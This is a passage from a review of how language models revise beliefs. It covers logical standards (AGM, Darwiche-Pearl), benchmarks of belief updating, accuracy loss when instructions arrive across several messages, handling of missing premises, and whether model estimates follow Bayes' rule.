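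It can also be unclear whether a new condition is an added requirement or another route to the same conclusion. A sample item on the quality-check form says that John feels smug if he buys a better rod to out-fish Jessica, and that he feels smug if he consistently beats her in fishing competitions. Consistently beating her could be a requirement for feeling smug about the rod, or just another reason to feel smug.

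The objection weakens Belief-R as a measure of error more than as a comparison with people. Models such as GPT-4 Turbo switched to "may or may not" much less often than Byrne's participants did, even though the questions were chosen because annotators agreed on them. Strict logic doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4 Turbo sometimes abandoned a conclusion it should have kept, which a strict logician would never do. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared people and models on conditional sentences in several languages. People and models did equally well on control items, but models did significantly worse when the right answer depended on what a speaker would mean.

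### The AGM postulates

Logicians have their own standard for good revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985. Their theory, AGM, is still the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It represents a person's beliefs as a set *K* that contains everything that follows from it. *K* + φ is the result of adding a new sentence φ to *K*, along with everything that follows from the two together. *K* ∗ φ is the result of revising *K* by φ, which may mean giving up some existing beliefs.

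| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ φ = Cn(*K* ∗ φ) | You believe whatever follows from your beliefs |
| Success | φ ∈ *K* ∗ φ | You accept the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ φ ⊆ *K* + φ | You add nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ *K*, then *K* + φ ⊆ *K* ∗ φ | If the new information contradicts nothing you believe, you give nothing up |
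| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is *K* ∗ φ | You don't end up contradicting yourself |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, *K* ∗ φ = *K* ∗ ψ | The wording of the information makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | *K* ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (*K* ∗ φ) + ψ | Learning two things at once gives you no more than revising by one and adding the other |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ *K* ∗ φ, then (*K* ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ *K* ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) | It also gives you no less, if the second is compatible with the result of the first revision |

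These postulates are rules for rational revision, not a description of what people do. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, says that real revisions that break them are irrational.

By that standard, most of Byrne's participants in the library group were irrational. The sentence about the library didn't contradict anything they believed, so Vacuity requires them to keep the conclusion. Writing the exception into the rule doesn't change this. If they believe that nothing is abnormal, and then learn that a closed library would be abnormal, Vacuity requires them to keep the first belief and infer that the library is open. AGM can't represent an assumption that we hold only until we learn something relevant to it. Wilie and colleagues cite AGM as a framework for rational revision, but in their update cases it gives the opposite of the answers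 they count as correct.

### Which belief to give up

The postulates are much less demanding when the new information does contradict something. Take a small set of beliefs: she has an essay, if she has an essay she will study late, and her sister plays the cello. It follows that she will study late. We then learn that she will not. At least one of the first two beliefs has to go, and all of these results satisfy all eight postulates:

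| Result | The essay | The rule | The cello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the rule | She has none | Kept | Kept |
| Trust the report of the essay | Kept | False in this case | Kept |
| Trust neither | No opinion | No opinion | Kept |
| Start again from the new information | No opinion | No opinion | No opinion |

The principle of minimal change, which people often use to summarise AGM, doesn't settle which of the first two results is correct, since each keeps one belief and gives up the other. The AGM postulates don't even rule out the last result, which drops the belief about the cello for no reason. That result satisfies inclusion because adding the news to the old beliefs produces a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. To exclude it, we need a further requirement to leave irrelevant beliefs alone, like the one Aravanis added to the rules for updates.

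To choose among the remaining revisions, theorists rank beliefs by how reluctant we are to give them up. AGM alone doesn't provide this ranking. DeReLab's program supplies one by letting specific facts override general rules, so its answer key depends on a view about which belief should be given up.

Another gap in AGM is that it has no way to mark whether a belief is derived from others, a criticism listed in the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026). Abe and Bob expect the same vote for different reasons, so they should react differently to the news about their party, but their belief sets are the same. The test with the three candidates depends on this difference in reasons, because a model has to know whether B won by priority, by score or by both. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, which is about changing facts in a model's weights, describes belief revision as a problem that philosophers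 have failed to solve concisely for decades.

### Whether to accept everything one is told

The success postulate requires us to believe any new information, and according to the survey, critics object to this. Suppose a friend texts that the library has shut because a bear got in. Most of us would believe the library has shut but wait for better evidence about the bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia covers several alternatives, including semi-revision, which lets us reject the new information, and selective revision, which lets us accept only part of it.

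Huang, Kwak and An count a model as robust when it keeps a right answer despite GPT-4o's arguments for a wrong one. If we treated each argument's conclusion as new information in AGM's sense, the Success postulate would require the model to accept it, so the models that gave in would be the rational ones. Park and colleagues, by contrast, expect the model to take the user's word that a statement no longer counts. Both expectations are sensible, but a model can only meet both if it judges who is speaking and what they are in a position to know.

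One repair is to treat the input as "somebody said B" instead of B. The model learns for certain only that the statement was made, and it can accept that without accepting B. We then need Bayes' rule, which is not part of AGM, to get from "somebody said B" to a degree of confidence in B.

### Revising more than once

AGM covers a single revision and barely constrains how one revision should affect the next. For example, a person who would conclude that Tweety can't fly if told at once that Tweety is a penguin might instead hear first that Tweety is a bird, then that Tweety is a penguin, and conclude that Tweety is a penguin that flies. Both revisions can satisfy all eight postulates.

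Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four extra rules to prevent this kind of thing. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) calls theirs perhaps the most influential approach to the problem. In each rule we learn φ and then ψ:

- If ψ entails φ, then (*K* ∗ φ) ∗ ψ = *K* ∗ ψ. Hearing "bird" before "penguin" makes no difference to where we end up.
- If ψ entails ¬φ, then (*K* ∗ φ) ∗ ψ = *K* ∗ ψ. When the later information contradicts the earlier, we end up as if we had never heard the earlier.
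- If φ ∈ *K* ∗ ψ, then φ ∈ (*K* ∗ φ) ∗ ψ. If ψ alone would lead us to believe φ, having already heard φ must not prevent it.
- If ¬φ ∉ *K* ∗ ψ, then ¬φ ∉ (*K* ∗ φ) ∗ ψ. If ψ alone would not lead us to reject φ, having already heard φ must not make us reject it.

The rule about contradictions can make us discard information that the contradiction doesn't affect. Suppose someone tells us "she's in the library and she has her laptop", and later "she's not in the library". The second message contradicts the first as a whole, so the rule requires us to ignore the entire first message, including the part about the laptop. If the laptop had come up in an earlier, separate message, we would keep that information. Most people would still believe she has her laptop in both cases, since being wrong about where she is doesn't make the speaker wrong about what she is carrying. A test that applied the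 rule strictly would mark that answer wrong.

### Tests built on logic

*AGM-Bench* applies these standards to seven language models, using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. It checks six postulates for single revisions and the Darwiche–Pearl rules for repeated ones. All the models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation (the benchmark's term for keeping unrelated beliefs stable).

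Losing an unrelated belief is a fault by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't always violate AGM. If the new information is consistent with the existing beliefs, the Vacuity postulate forbids the loss. If it isn't, the eight postulates allow the loss, as in the cello example, and requiring stability there goes beyond AGM.

Over repeated revisions, the models kept retracted information (inertia) and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect (over-revision). Both errors appeared in the same problems, as we would expect if models keep no reliable record. This is harder to explain if one of the two errors is the main one.

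Models trained to reason, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated. In DeReLab, however, extended thinking nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's inertia in conversations with many new facts. This difference may arise because DeReLab mostly adds facts, while repeated revision requires replacing information that has already been replaced. Models that perform better at first also have more room to decline. Because o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, their results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

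Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona's *ReviseQA* adds or removes facts and rules at each turn of a conversation, and the model has to reassess its conclusion. Because the researchers decide which statements to remove, the right answer is whatever follows from those that remain, which makes it hard to dispute. The models they tested often failed to stay logically consistent as the statements changed. The test can't show how a model would choose between two beliefs that can't both be true.

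Another way to avoid disputes is to use questions with no single right answer. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is acceptable, and checks only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures, so a model can give consistent answers and still reason badly from them.

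### What human baselines could settle

The experiments on the suppression effect are the most useful human baseline for Belief-R, but they used only a few stories, and only some offered the same three answer choices. Belief-R's own annotators can't serve as a baseline because their votes determined the answer key. Five new readers would probably agree with the key less often than the original five did, because questions were kept based on the original readers' agreement. Giving Belief-R to new readers would show how many update cases an ordinary person "fails", and a model could then lose marks only when it departs from how most people understand the text.

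A human baseline can't establish what follows from the premises, though. About half of Dieussaert's participants concluded that a student with no essay won't study late, which is a fallacy in classical logic. An answer key made by majority vote could mark that inference correct. People's answers do show how they understand a sentence, which an assistant needs to know when a user mentions the library's opening hours.

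Stenning and van Lambalgen also note that group percentages don't show how any one person reasons, and recommend looking at each person's answers across all four inferences. The same method would help with models. A model that keeps the conclusion about the library because it reads "if" strictly should also reject both fallacies, with or without the extra sentences, while a model that keeps it out of inertia need not. Belief-R contains only the two valid inferences, so its scores can't be used to tell these models apart.

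## Why answers suffer when a text arrives in parts

The stories in Belief-R contain enough text for readers to reach a conclusion, even if people disagree about which one. Users often give a model less. Someone asks how long a job will take, mentions its size two messages later, and adds a complication after that. The model has to detect that information is missing, decide whether to answer anyway, and revise its answer when the rest arrives.

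### Whether models notice that something is missing

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after removing the thing each question was about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, and answered the rest. Guessing made the models less accurate. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question, it was right only on the complete version 97 times and only on the incomplete version 20 times.

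Agents, models that carry out a task step by step, can act even when the task description is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description with an unreadable placeholder and let models either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 94.6% in an online shop and 36.7% in a science simulation. It could still see its previous actions, which may have hinted at the goal. But across the study, models sometimes acknowledged that the task information was missing and acted anyway.

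When models do ask a question, they usually ask about the missing information. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had three models build block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number, as in "Stack blue blocks to the right of the green ones." Of the models' 168 questions, 164 were about the omitted detail.

Models can also stick to the supplied text when told to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models answered questions using reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding a sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to zero and 6%. The high rates therefore reflect the models' default behavior, which is often reasonable because many users want a model to add what it knows.

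Models seem to check whether they have enough information to answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small open-weight models school maths problems and asked questions that the problems didn't contain enough information to answer. In one, Jones has 14 items and the problem doesn't mention prices. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When asked for the total given that Jones sells each item for $3, it answered $42.

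Gemma-4-26B, the largest of the four, responded that the question couldn't be answered in 90.7% of cases when the added premise was useless, and in 78.7% when it could be used in a calculation. Madiraju acknowledges that working out $42 is a sensible reply to someone who has just supplied the price. It is riskier when the $3 comes from a search result or another program. The finding also suggests that guessing is dangerous, because an invented number gives the model something to calculate with and removes the gap that might have alerted it.

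A model that notices a gap has several options. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, scored them as follows in order to train models:

| Response to a missing premise | Score |
|---|---|
| Ask for it | 1.0 |
| Give a formula with the missing quantity left open | 0.6 |
| Say that the question can't be answered | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer | −0.3 |
| Invent a value without saying so | −1.0 |

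Some people would consider an answer that states its assumptions at least as good as a refusal. For example, someone who asks for directions without mentioning a car may well prefer directions that begin "assuming you're on foot" to none at all. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore counts answers that state their assumptions separately from answers that show no sign of recognising that information is missing.

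Ordinary training seems to encourage models to make up missing information without saying so. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and strengthens the behaviour that scores higher. When they used only solvable problems and rewarded only right answers, its accuracy on school maths rose from 83.7% to 93.9%. On problems with a missing premise, its score for responding well fell from 22.8 to 8.7, and the larger Qwen3-14B's score fell from 29.2 to 5.3. If only definite answers earn a reward, training does not strengthen any other response.

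### Instructions delivered in pieces

An early answer would do little harm if models put it right once the missing text arrived. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether they do. One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces:

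1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He's trying to get to 60 total.
5. The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, it is sensible to conclude that the answer is three hours, just as it is sensible to conclude that Tweety the bird flies until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The fifth piece gives a reason to drop the three-hour answer.

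Each model attempted every problem under three conditions. In the full condition, it got the original instruction in one message. In the piecemeal condition, GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one piece per message, and the model could reply after each message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. In the joined-up condition, the model got all the pieces as a list in one message, which tested whether splitting and rewording the instruction was enough to make answers worse.

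Laban and colleagues ran 600 instructions from six tasks through 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times in each condition. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Full | Joined-up | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
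| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, the piecemeal score was 39% below the full score. The joined-up score was only about 5% below it, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong and weak models lost similar proportions. Extended thinking didn't prevent the loss in o3 and DeepSeek-R1, although it nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's inertia in DeReLab. One possible reason for the difference is that the models in DeReLab replied with single words, so the context held no wrong working for them to build on.

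The researchers split the loss into a drop in best-case ability and a rise in unreliability. They ran each instruction ten times, measuring ability by the 90th-percentile score and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average falls from 90% to 60%. It might now always solve six tasks in ten and never solve the others, which would be a loss of ability but not reliability. Or it might still be able to solve nine of the ten, but manage each only about two times in three, which would be a loss of reliability but not ability. The results were closer to the second pattern. Best-case ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

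The division between ability and unreliability is crude for the four tasks scored as right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has the same 90th-percentile score as one that always solves it, so even a steep fall in the chance of success counts mostly as unreliability. The figures show that the models could often still solve the problems, but not that they kept nearly all of their ability.

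Conversation alone doesn't make answers worse. When the user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document two sentences at a time and asked for a translation of everything so far, both models did about as well as with the whole document. Each new sentence adds to the translation without requiring changes to what the model has already written. On tasks where later pieces do change the answer, both models became markedly less reliable with as few as two messages.

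### Guessing early

Laban and colleagues think that models propose full solutions too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those solutions when the real details arrive. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth.

The researchers didn't control when the models answered, so other differences between the conversations may account for part of this gap. Even when the models waited to answer, they averaged 64.4, well below the roughly 80 they averaged on the same two tasks when they got everything at once, so something besides answering too early also lowers their scores.

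Answer length is more direct evidence that models build on their guesses. In four of the tasks, the final answers in piecemeal conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even working programs were 27% longer. We would expect this if models patch an old draft and leave in parts that only an abandoned assumption required.

Early guesses don't explain another finding. In the summary task, the user added documents with every message, and the models tended to neglect those from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth message, 20% of their citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% to those from the second or third. The middle documents were still relevant, so neglecting them is better evidence that the models keep no reliable record than that they cling to old conclusions.

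### Misreading the user

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is reasonable for a model to guess early. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model that has only part of a request answers as a typical user would want. On this account, answers suffer when the actual user wants something else and the model doesn't detect the mismatch.

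The simulated user never says that a guess was wrong, so a wrong guess is easy to miss. If a model assumes that Jay needs ten snowballs and the user replies "He can make 20 snowballs per hour", the reply doesn't confirm the assumption in the test, though a person might read it that way. One of the rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from failed conversations is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it.

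They express the argument as a sum over the things the user might want:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Some researchers argue that a model's performance depends on how well it works out what a request is and how well it carries out a request it understands. They argue that conversation damages only the model's ability to work out the request, and that a larger model can't repair this because the missing information isn't in the context.

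That last step holds early in the conversation but not at the end. By the final message, the user has supplied every piece, and the joined-up condition shows that models can work out the task from those pieces. The context leaves open only what the user thinks of the model's earlier guesses. The argument therefore works as an account of how models misread the user's silence, but it doesn't prove that the information is unavailable to them.

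To test their account, Liu and colleagues added a go-between model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, which a second model then answers. They gave the go-between rules drawn from a few example conversations. They also put the pieces into a natural order, since jumbled pieces might confuse anyone. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| Task | Full | Piecemeal | Rewritten |
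|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 |
| Database query | 96.3 | 49.4 | 64.5 |
| Software tools | 90.2 | 35.6 | 76.2 |
| School maths | 94.5 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

On average, rewriting recovered 24 points for GPT-5.2, 20 for GPT-4o-mini and 21 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended thinking, which is 55% to 62% of what each model had lost. Helping the model remember did much less. For GPT-4o-mini, a memory system raised the average from 53.6 to 56.5, and a summary raised it to 54.7.

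These results make simple forgetting an unlikely cause, but they don't show that misread intent is the cause. The go-between clarifies what the user wants, but it also removes the earlier replies, since the second model sees only the rewritten request. Rewriting would help just as much if the problem were that models copy their own mistakes.

### Carrying earlier reasoning forward

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say they believe answers suffer because models tend to repeat their earlier reasoning, whether it was right or wrong. They call this tendency "contextual inertia". In one of their conversations, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and says that he went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. Before the user gives the price, the model invents an insurance policy that pays 80% of the bill. When the user says the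 price is $125 an hour, the model correctly calculates that 24 hours cost $3,000, but then subtracts the insurance payment and answers $600.

Chen and colleagues measured this tendency by asking GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely a model's final reply followed the reasoning of the reply before it. The ratings were usually high, and their distribution was nearly the same whether the conversation ended in a right or wrong answer. The pattern held for GPT-5-mini and o3, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rating.

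High similarity isn't necessarily a fault, however. The scale gives a 4 to a reply that keeps the same steps and changes only the numbers, which is often the right response to new information. A model that dropped the insurance from John's bill and kept the rest of the calculation would also have scored high. The scores show that models reuse their reasoning after both good and bad histories, but not how often that reuse was a mistake.

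To find the source of the wrong answers, the researchers took problems that a model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information at once, and gave GPT-4o the conversations in which the model had failed when it came in parts. GPT-4o attributed between 70% and 90% of the failures to earlier replies that were either wrong or misleading given what came later, and the rest to new mistakes in the final reply. The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is, because nearly every such conversation contains an early reply based on too little information, so a judge looking for an earlier reply to blame will usually find one.

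The most useful evidence comes from conversations in which the user starts with a complete problem that contains some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. The model has no need to guess at missing information, and the user says plainly what has changed. Performance still fell by about 10%, compared with more than 20% when the same kind of problem arrived in pieces, so guessing early and misreading what the user left unsaid don't explain the whole loss. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the losses were about 2% for corrected problems and under 7% for problems given in pieces.

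So an explicit correction seems to help, but models still do worse than they would with the corrected problem alone. (The researchers go on to train models against this tendency, using their answers to the complete problem as a guide.)

### Separating the explanations

A conversation that gives a task in parts differs from a single complete instruction in two ways. It spreads the user's information over several messages, and it adds the model's earlier replies to the context. Researchers have varied each of these without the other, but in separate experiments. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks used by Laban and colleagues.

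| | Model's earlier replies in the context | No earlier replies in the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Information scattered over several messages** | 59.1 (piecemeal) | Partial recovery, on school maths only (Huang and colleagues) |
| **All the information in one message** | 76.6 (piecemeal, then restated) | 90.9 (joined-up) |

In the restated condition, the simulated user ended the piecemeal conversation by repeating every piece in a single message. This recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points that separate the piecemeal condition from the joined-up one. The final message contained the same information as the joined-up condition, so the remaining 14.3-point gap must come from the earlier messages in the context.

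When Huang and colleagues replaced each of the model's replies with a short placeholder and left the user's messages unchanged, accuracy on maths problems given in parts partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had originally invented a detail early on and carried it into its later replies. In another, faulty reasoning from earlier turns had led it to declare the problem impossible.

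Studies of agents suggest the same, and misreading the user is an unlikely explanation for their results because the task is stated at the start. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three models on eight tasks, including mazes, web shopping and puzzles. One version of each agent kept its whole history, while another deleted all but the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. Clearing the history raised the average score from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds didn't improve on this overall.

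The agents did better with less information, so something in the history was probably hurting them. Wan and colleagues think it was the agents' own replies. As the history grew, the models' attention to those replies rose steadily, while their attention to messages from the environment stayed about the same. Each word of a new reply also drew heavily on the words at about the same position in earlier replies, as if the model were copying a template. But clearing the history deletes old observations along with old replies, so we can't tell from the scores which of them hurt performance. We can't tell from the attention measurements either, because blocking attention to earlier answers helped some models and hurt others in the withdrawal study by Park and colleagues.

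Neither restating the information nor removing the replies closes the gap, so misreading and copying probably both contribute. A firmer answer would need the same models and problems in all four cells of the table. It would also need changes to the content of the replies and to what the user says about them:

- Have the user add, before the last piece, that the model's earlier assumptions were wrong. If models mainly mistake silence for approval, this should restore most of the lost score with the replies left in place.
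- Replace only the model's first guess with a clarifying question. If guessing early is the main problem, this should help nearly as much as removing every reply.
- Show the model the same wrong guess but attribute it to another assistant. If models favour their own reasoning, as Gemma 3 12B favoured its own answers about latitudes, the loss should shrink. If they copy whatever is in the context, it should stay the same.

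Such tests would also need cases where later pieces seem important but don't change the answer. Without these cases, the tests couldn't show whether a remedy for copying also makes models drop sound conclusions.

### Newer models

GPT-5.2 lost as much in the piecemeal condition as the models of 2025 had. Results from later tests are mixed, and many of the tests can't isolate the loss caused by conversation itself. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions real patients asked, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Follow-up questions differ from opening ones, though, and may be harder. The graders in ToolTurns also couldn't see the evidence a model had gathered earlier, so they may have marked down answers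 that relied on it. *MIRAGE* (2026), which varies the state of the conversation while asking about evidence from a user's past, found GPT-5 nearly stable, with 94.0% of its right answers retained, compared with 73.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The closest repeat of the original experiment is *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026). Handa and Azad tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on 750 multi-step factual questions. For example, one clue describes something as created by whoever voices Glenn Quagmire, so the model has to identify the actor before it can use the clue. They used the same three conditions as the original and ran each question five times.

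When the models answered from memory, their average score fell by 17%, from 23.0 to 19.0 out of 100. Rewording the clues accounted for 2.5 points of the drop, and delivering them over several messages accounted for 1.5. When a search program supplied documents at each turn, the average loss was 11.7%. Much of that loss arose because the reworded clues made poorer search queries, a problem unrelated to how a model revises its conclusions. But even when the program found all the relevant passages in both conditions, answers scored 11.6 points lower when the clues came in parts.

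These losses are much smaller than 39%. The newer models may be one reason, but the tasks also differ. The answer to a factual question is usually a name or a date, which gives a model less to build on than a half-finished program does. Unreliability again rose more (47%) than best-case ability fell (1.9 points).

The models also differed from one another more than the earlier results suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions but still lost 5.4 points on average with search. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its answers varied nearly twice as much from run to run. Gemma also showed little inertia in DeReLab, but two tests are too few to establish a general strength, and neither included the leading models of late 2026.

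## Whether models change their estimates by the right amount

When a user asks how long Jay needs to collect his snowballs, the answer is right or wrong. Many other questions call for an estimate, such as how likely it is that a supplier will miss a deadline or that a patient has a blood clot. New information seldom settles such a question, but it should raise or lower the estimate, and a model can change the estimate too little or too much.

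### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right amount when we know how strong the evidence is. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplier will miss a deadline. She then hears that the supplier is hiring temporary staff, which is four times as likely if the supplier will miss the deadline as if it won't. Her odds were 30 to 70, or 3/7. Multiplying by 4 gives 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. If she had raised her estimate to only 35%, she would have under-reacted. Raising it to 90% would make sense only if the evidence were 21 times as likely when the supplier will miss the deadline as when it won't.

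In the experiment where Gemma 3 12B heard from a fictional adviser, the researchers stated the adviser's accuracy, so they could calculate how much the model should change its estimate. Advice from someone who is right 80% of the time should multiply the odds by 4, since 80/20 is 4. Outside such experiments, people rarely know the number to multiply by, so researchers also use a test that doesn't require it.

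### Predicting one's own next change

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier will be late, and she hasn't yet found out whether it is hiring. She believes that late suppliers hire temporary staff 80% of the time and punctual ones 20% of the time. There is then a 38% chance that she will learn the supplier is hiring, which would raise her estimate to 63%, and a 62% chance that she will learn it isn't, which would lower her estimate to about 10%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 30%, the same as her current estimate.

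This holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, whatever the evidence:

average of the possible new estimates = current estimate

Statisticians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. If the manager expected the news to raise her estimate on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. She can predict that her estimate is more likely to fall than to rise, but the falls are smaller than the rises and the average change is zero. People often summarise the property by saying that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change, which isn't strictly true.

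To test a model for this, researchers collect many estimates and the changes that followed, and fit a line:

change = *a* + *b* × earlier estimate

For a rational reasoner, the slope *b* is zero. A positive slope means high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which researchers call entrenchment. A negative slope means estimates tend to move back from the extremes, a sign of over-reaction. The table shows why, using a hypothetical reasoner who sees evidence that points the right way twice as often as the wrong way.

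| How strong the reasoner takes the evidence to be | Average estimate after starting at 90% | Average estimate after starting at 10% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely if true (correct) | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Four times as likely | 87% | 13% | −0.07 |
| One and a half times as likely | 90.4% | 9.6% | +0.01 |

A reasoner that exaggerates the evidence raises a 90% estimate a little when the evidence agrees with it and lowers it a lot when it doesn't. Underrating weak evidence barely affects the slope. A reasoner that ignores all evidence gets a slope of exactly zero because its estimates never change, so the test can miss the simplest form of inertia. A large positive slope usually requires another bias, such as a habit of finding extra support for what one already thinks.

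### Entrenchment while models reason

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how far each step favoured the claim.

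The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, type of question and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A slope of 0.1 means that the gap between a model that starts at 80% and one that starts at 40% grows by four points with each step of reasoning. Telling the models to challenge their initial view made little difference. The average slope, including runs in which a model debated a copy of itself, was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to their view.

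In forecasting, more entrenched set-ups also made worse predictions. Those with a slope near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but they compared different models and prompts, so some other trait of weak forecasters could cause both the entrenchment and the inaccuracy. When copies of a model debated each other, their forecasts no longer showed entrenchment. Twelve of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

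The experiment shows that models grow more confident in a first impression as they reason, without receiving any outside evidence. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of confirmation bias than DeReLab's bias gap is. The ratings may exaggerate the effect, because written reasoning often begins tentatively and ends with a conclusion, and a judge may mistake firmer wording for greater confidence. Two people who rated about 20 problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they would read firm wording the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule out this error.

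In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context, and measured the probability it gave each option. Since the model received no new information, these probabilities should have stayed the same on average. Instead, they drifted for about five answers and then settled. So a model's estimates can move predictably even without new evidence or long arguments, though not necessarily toward its first answer.

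### Inferring a hidden quantity

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on tasks where the right estimate could be calculated after every message. The researchers read the models' estimates from the probabilities of the answer options, so the models could not reason before answering.

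In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per message, and predicted the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the right probability of heads after *n* flips with *h* heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight heads in ten flips, for example, it is 9/12, or 75%. All the models' estimates changed in roughly the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

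In another task, a model read 50 film ratings from an unknown viewer. It had to identify which of four types the viewer was and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the film titles with labels so the model couldn't rely on what it knew about the films. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

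| Model | Type of viewer | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
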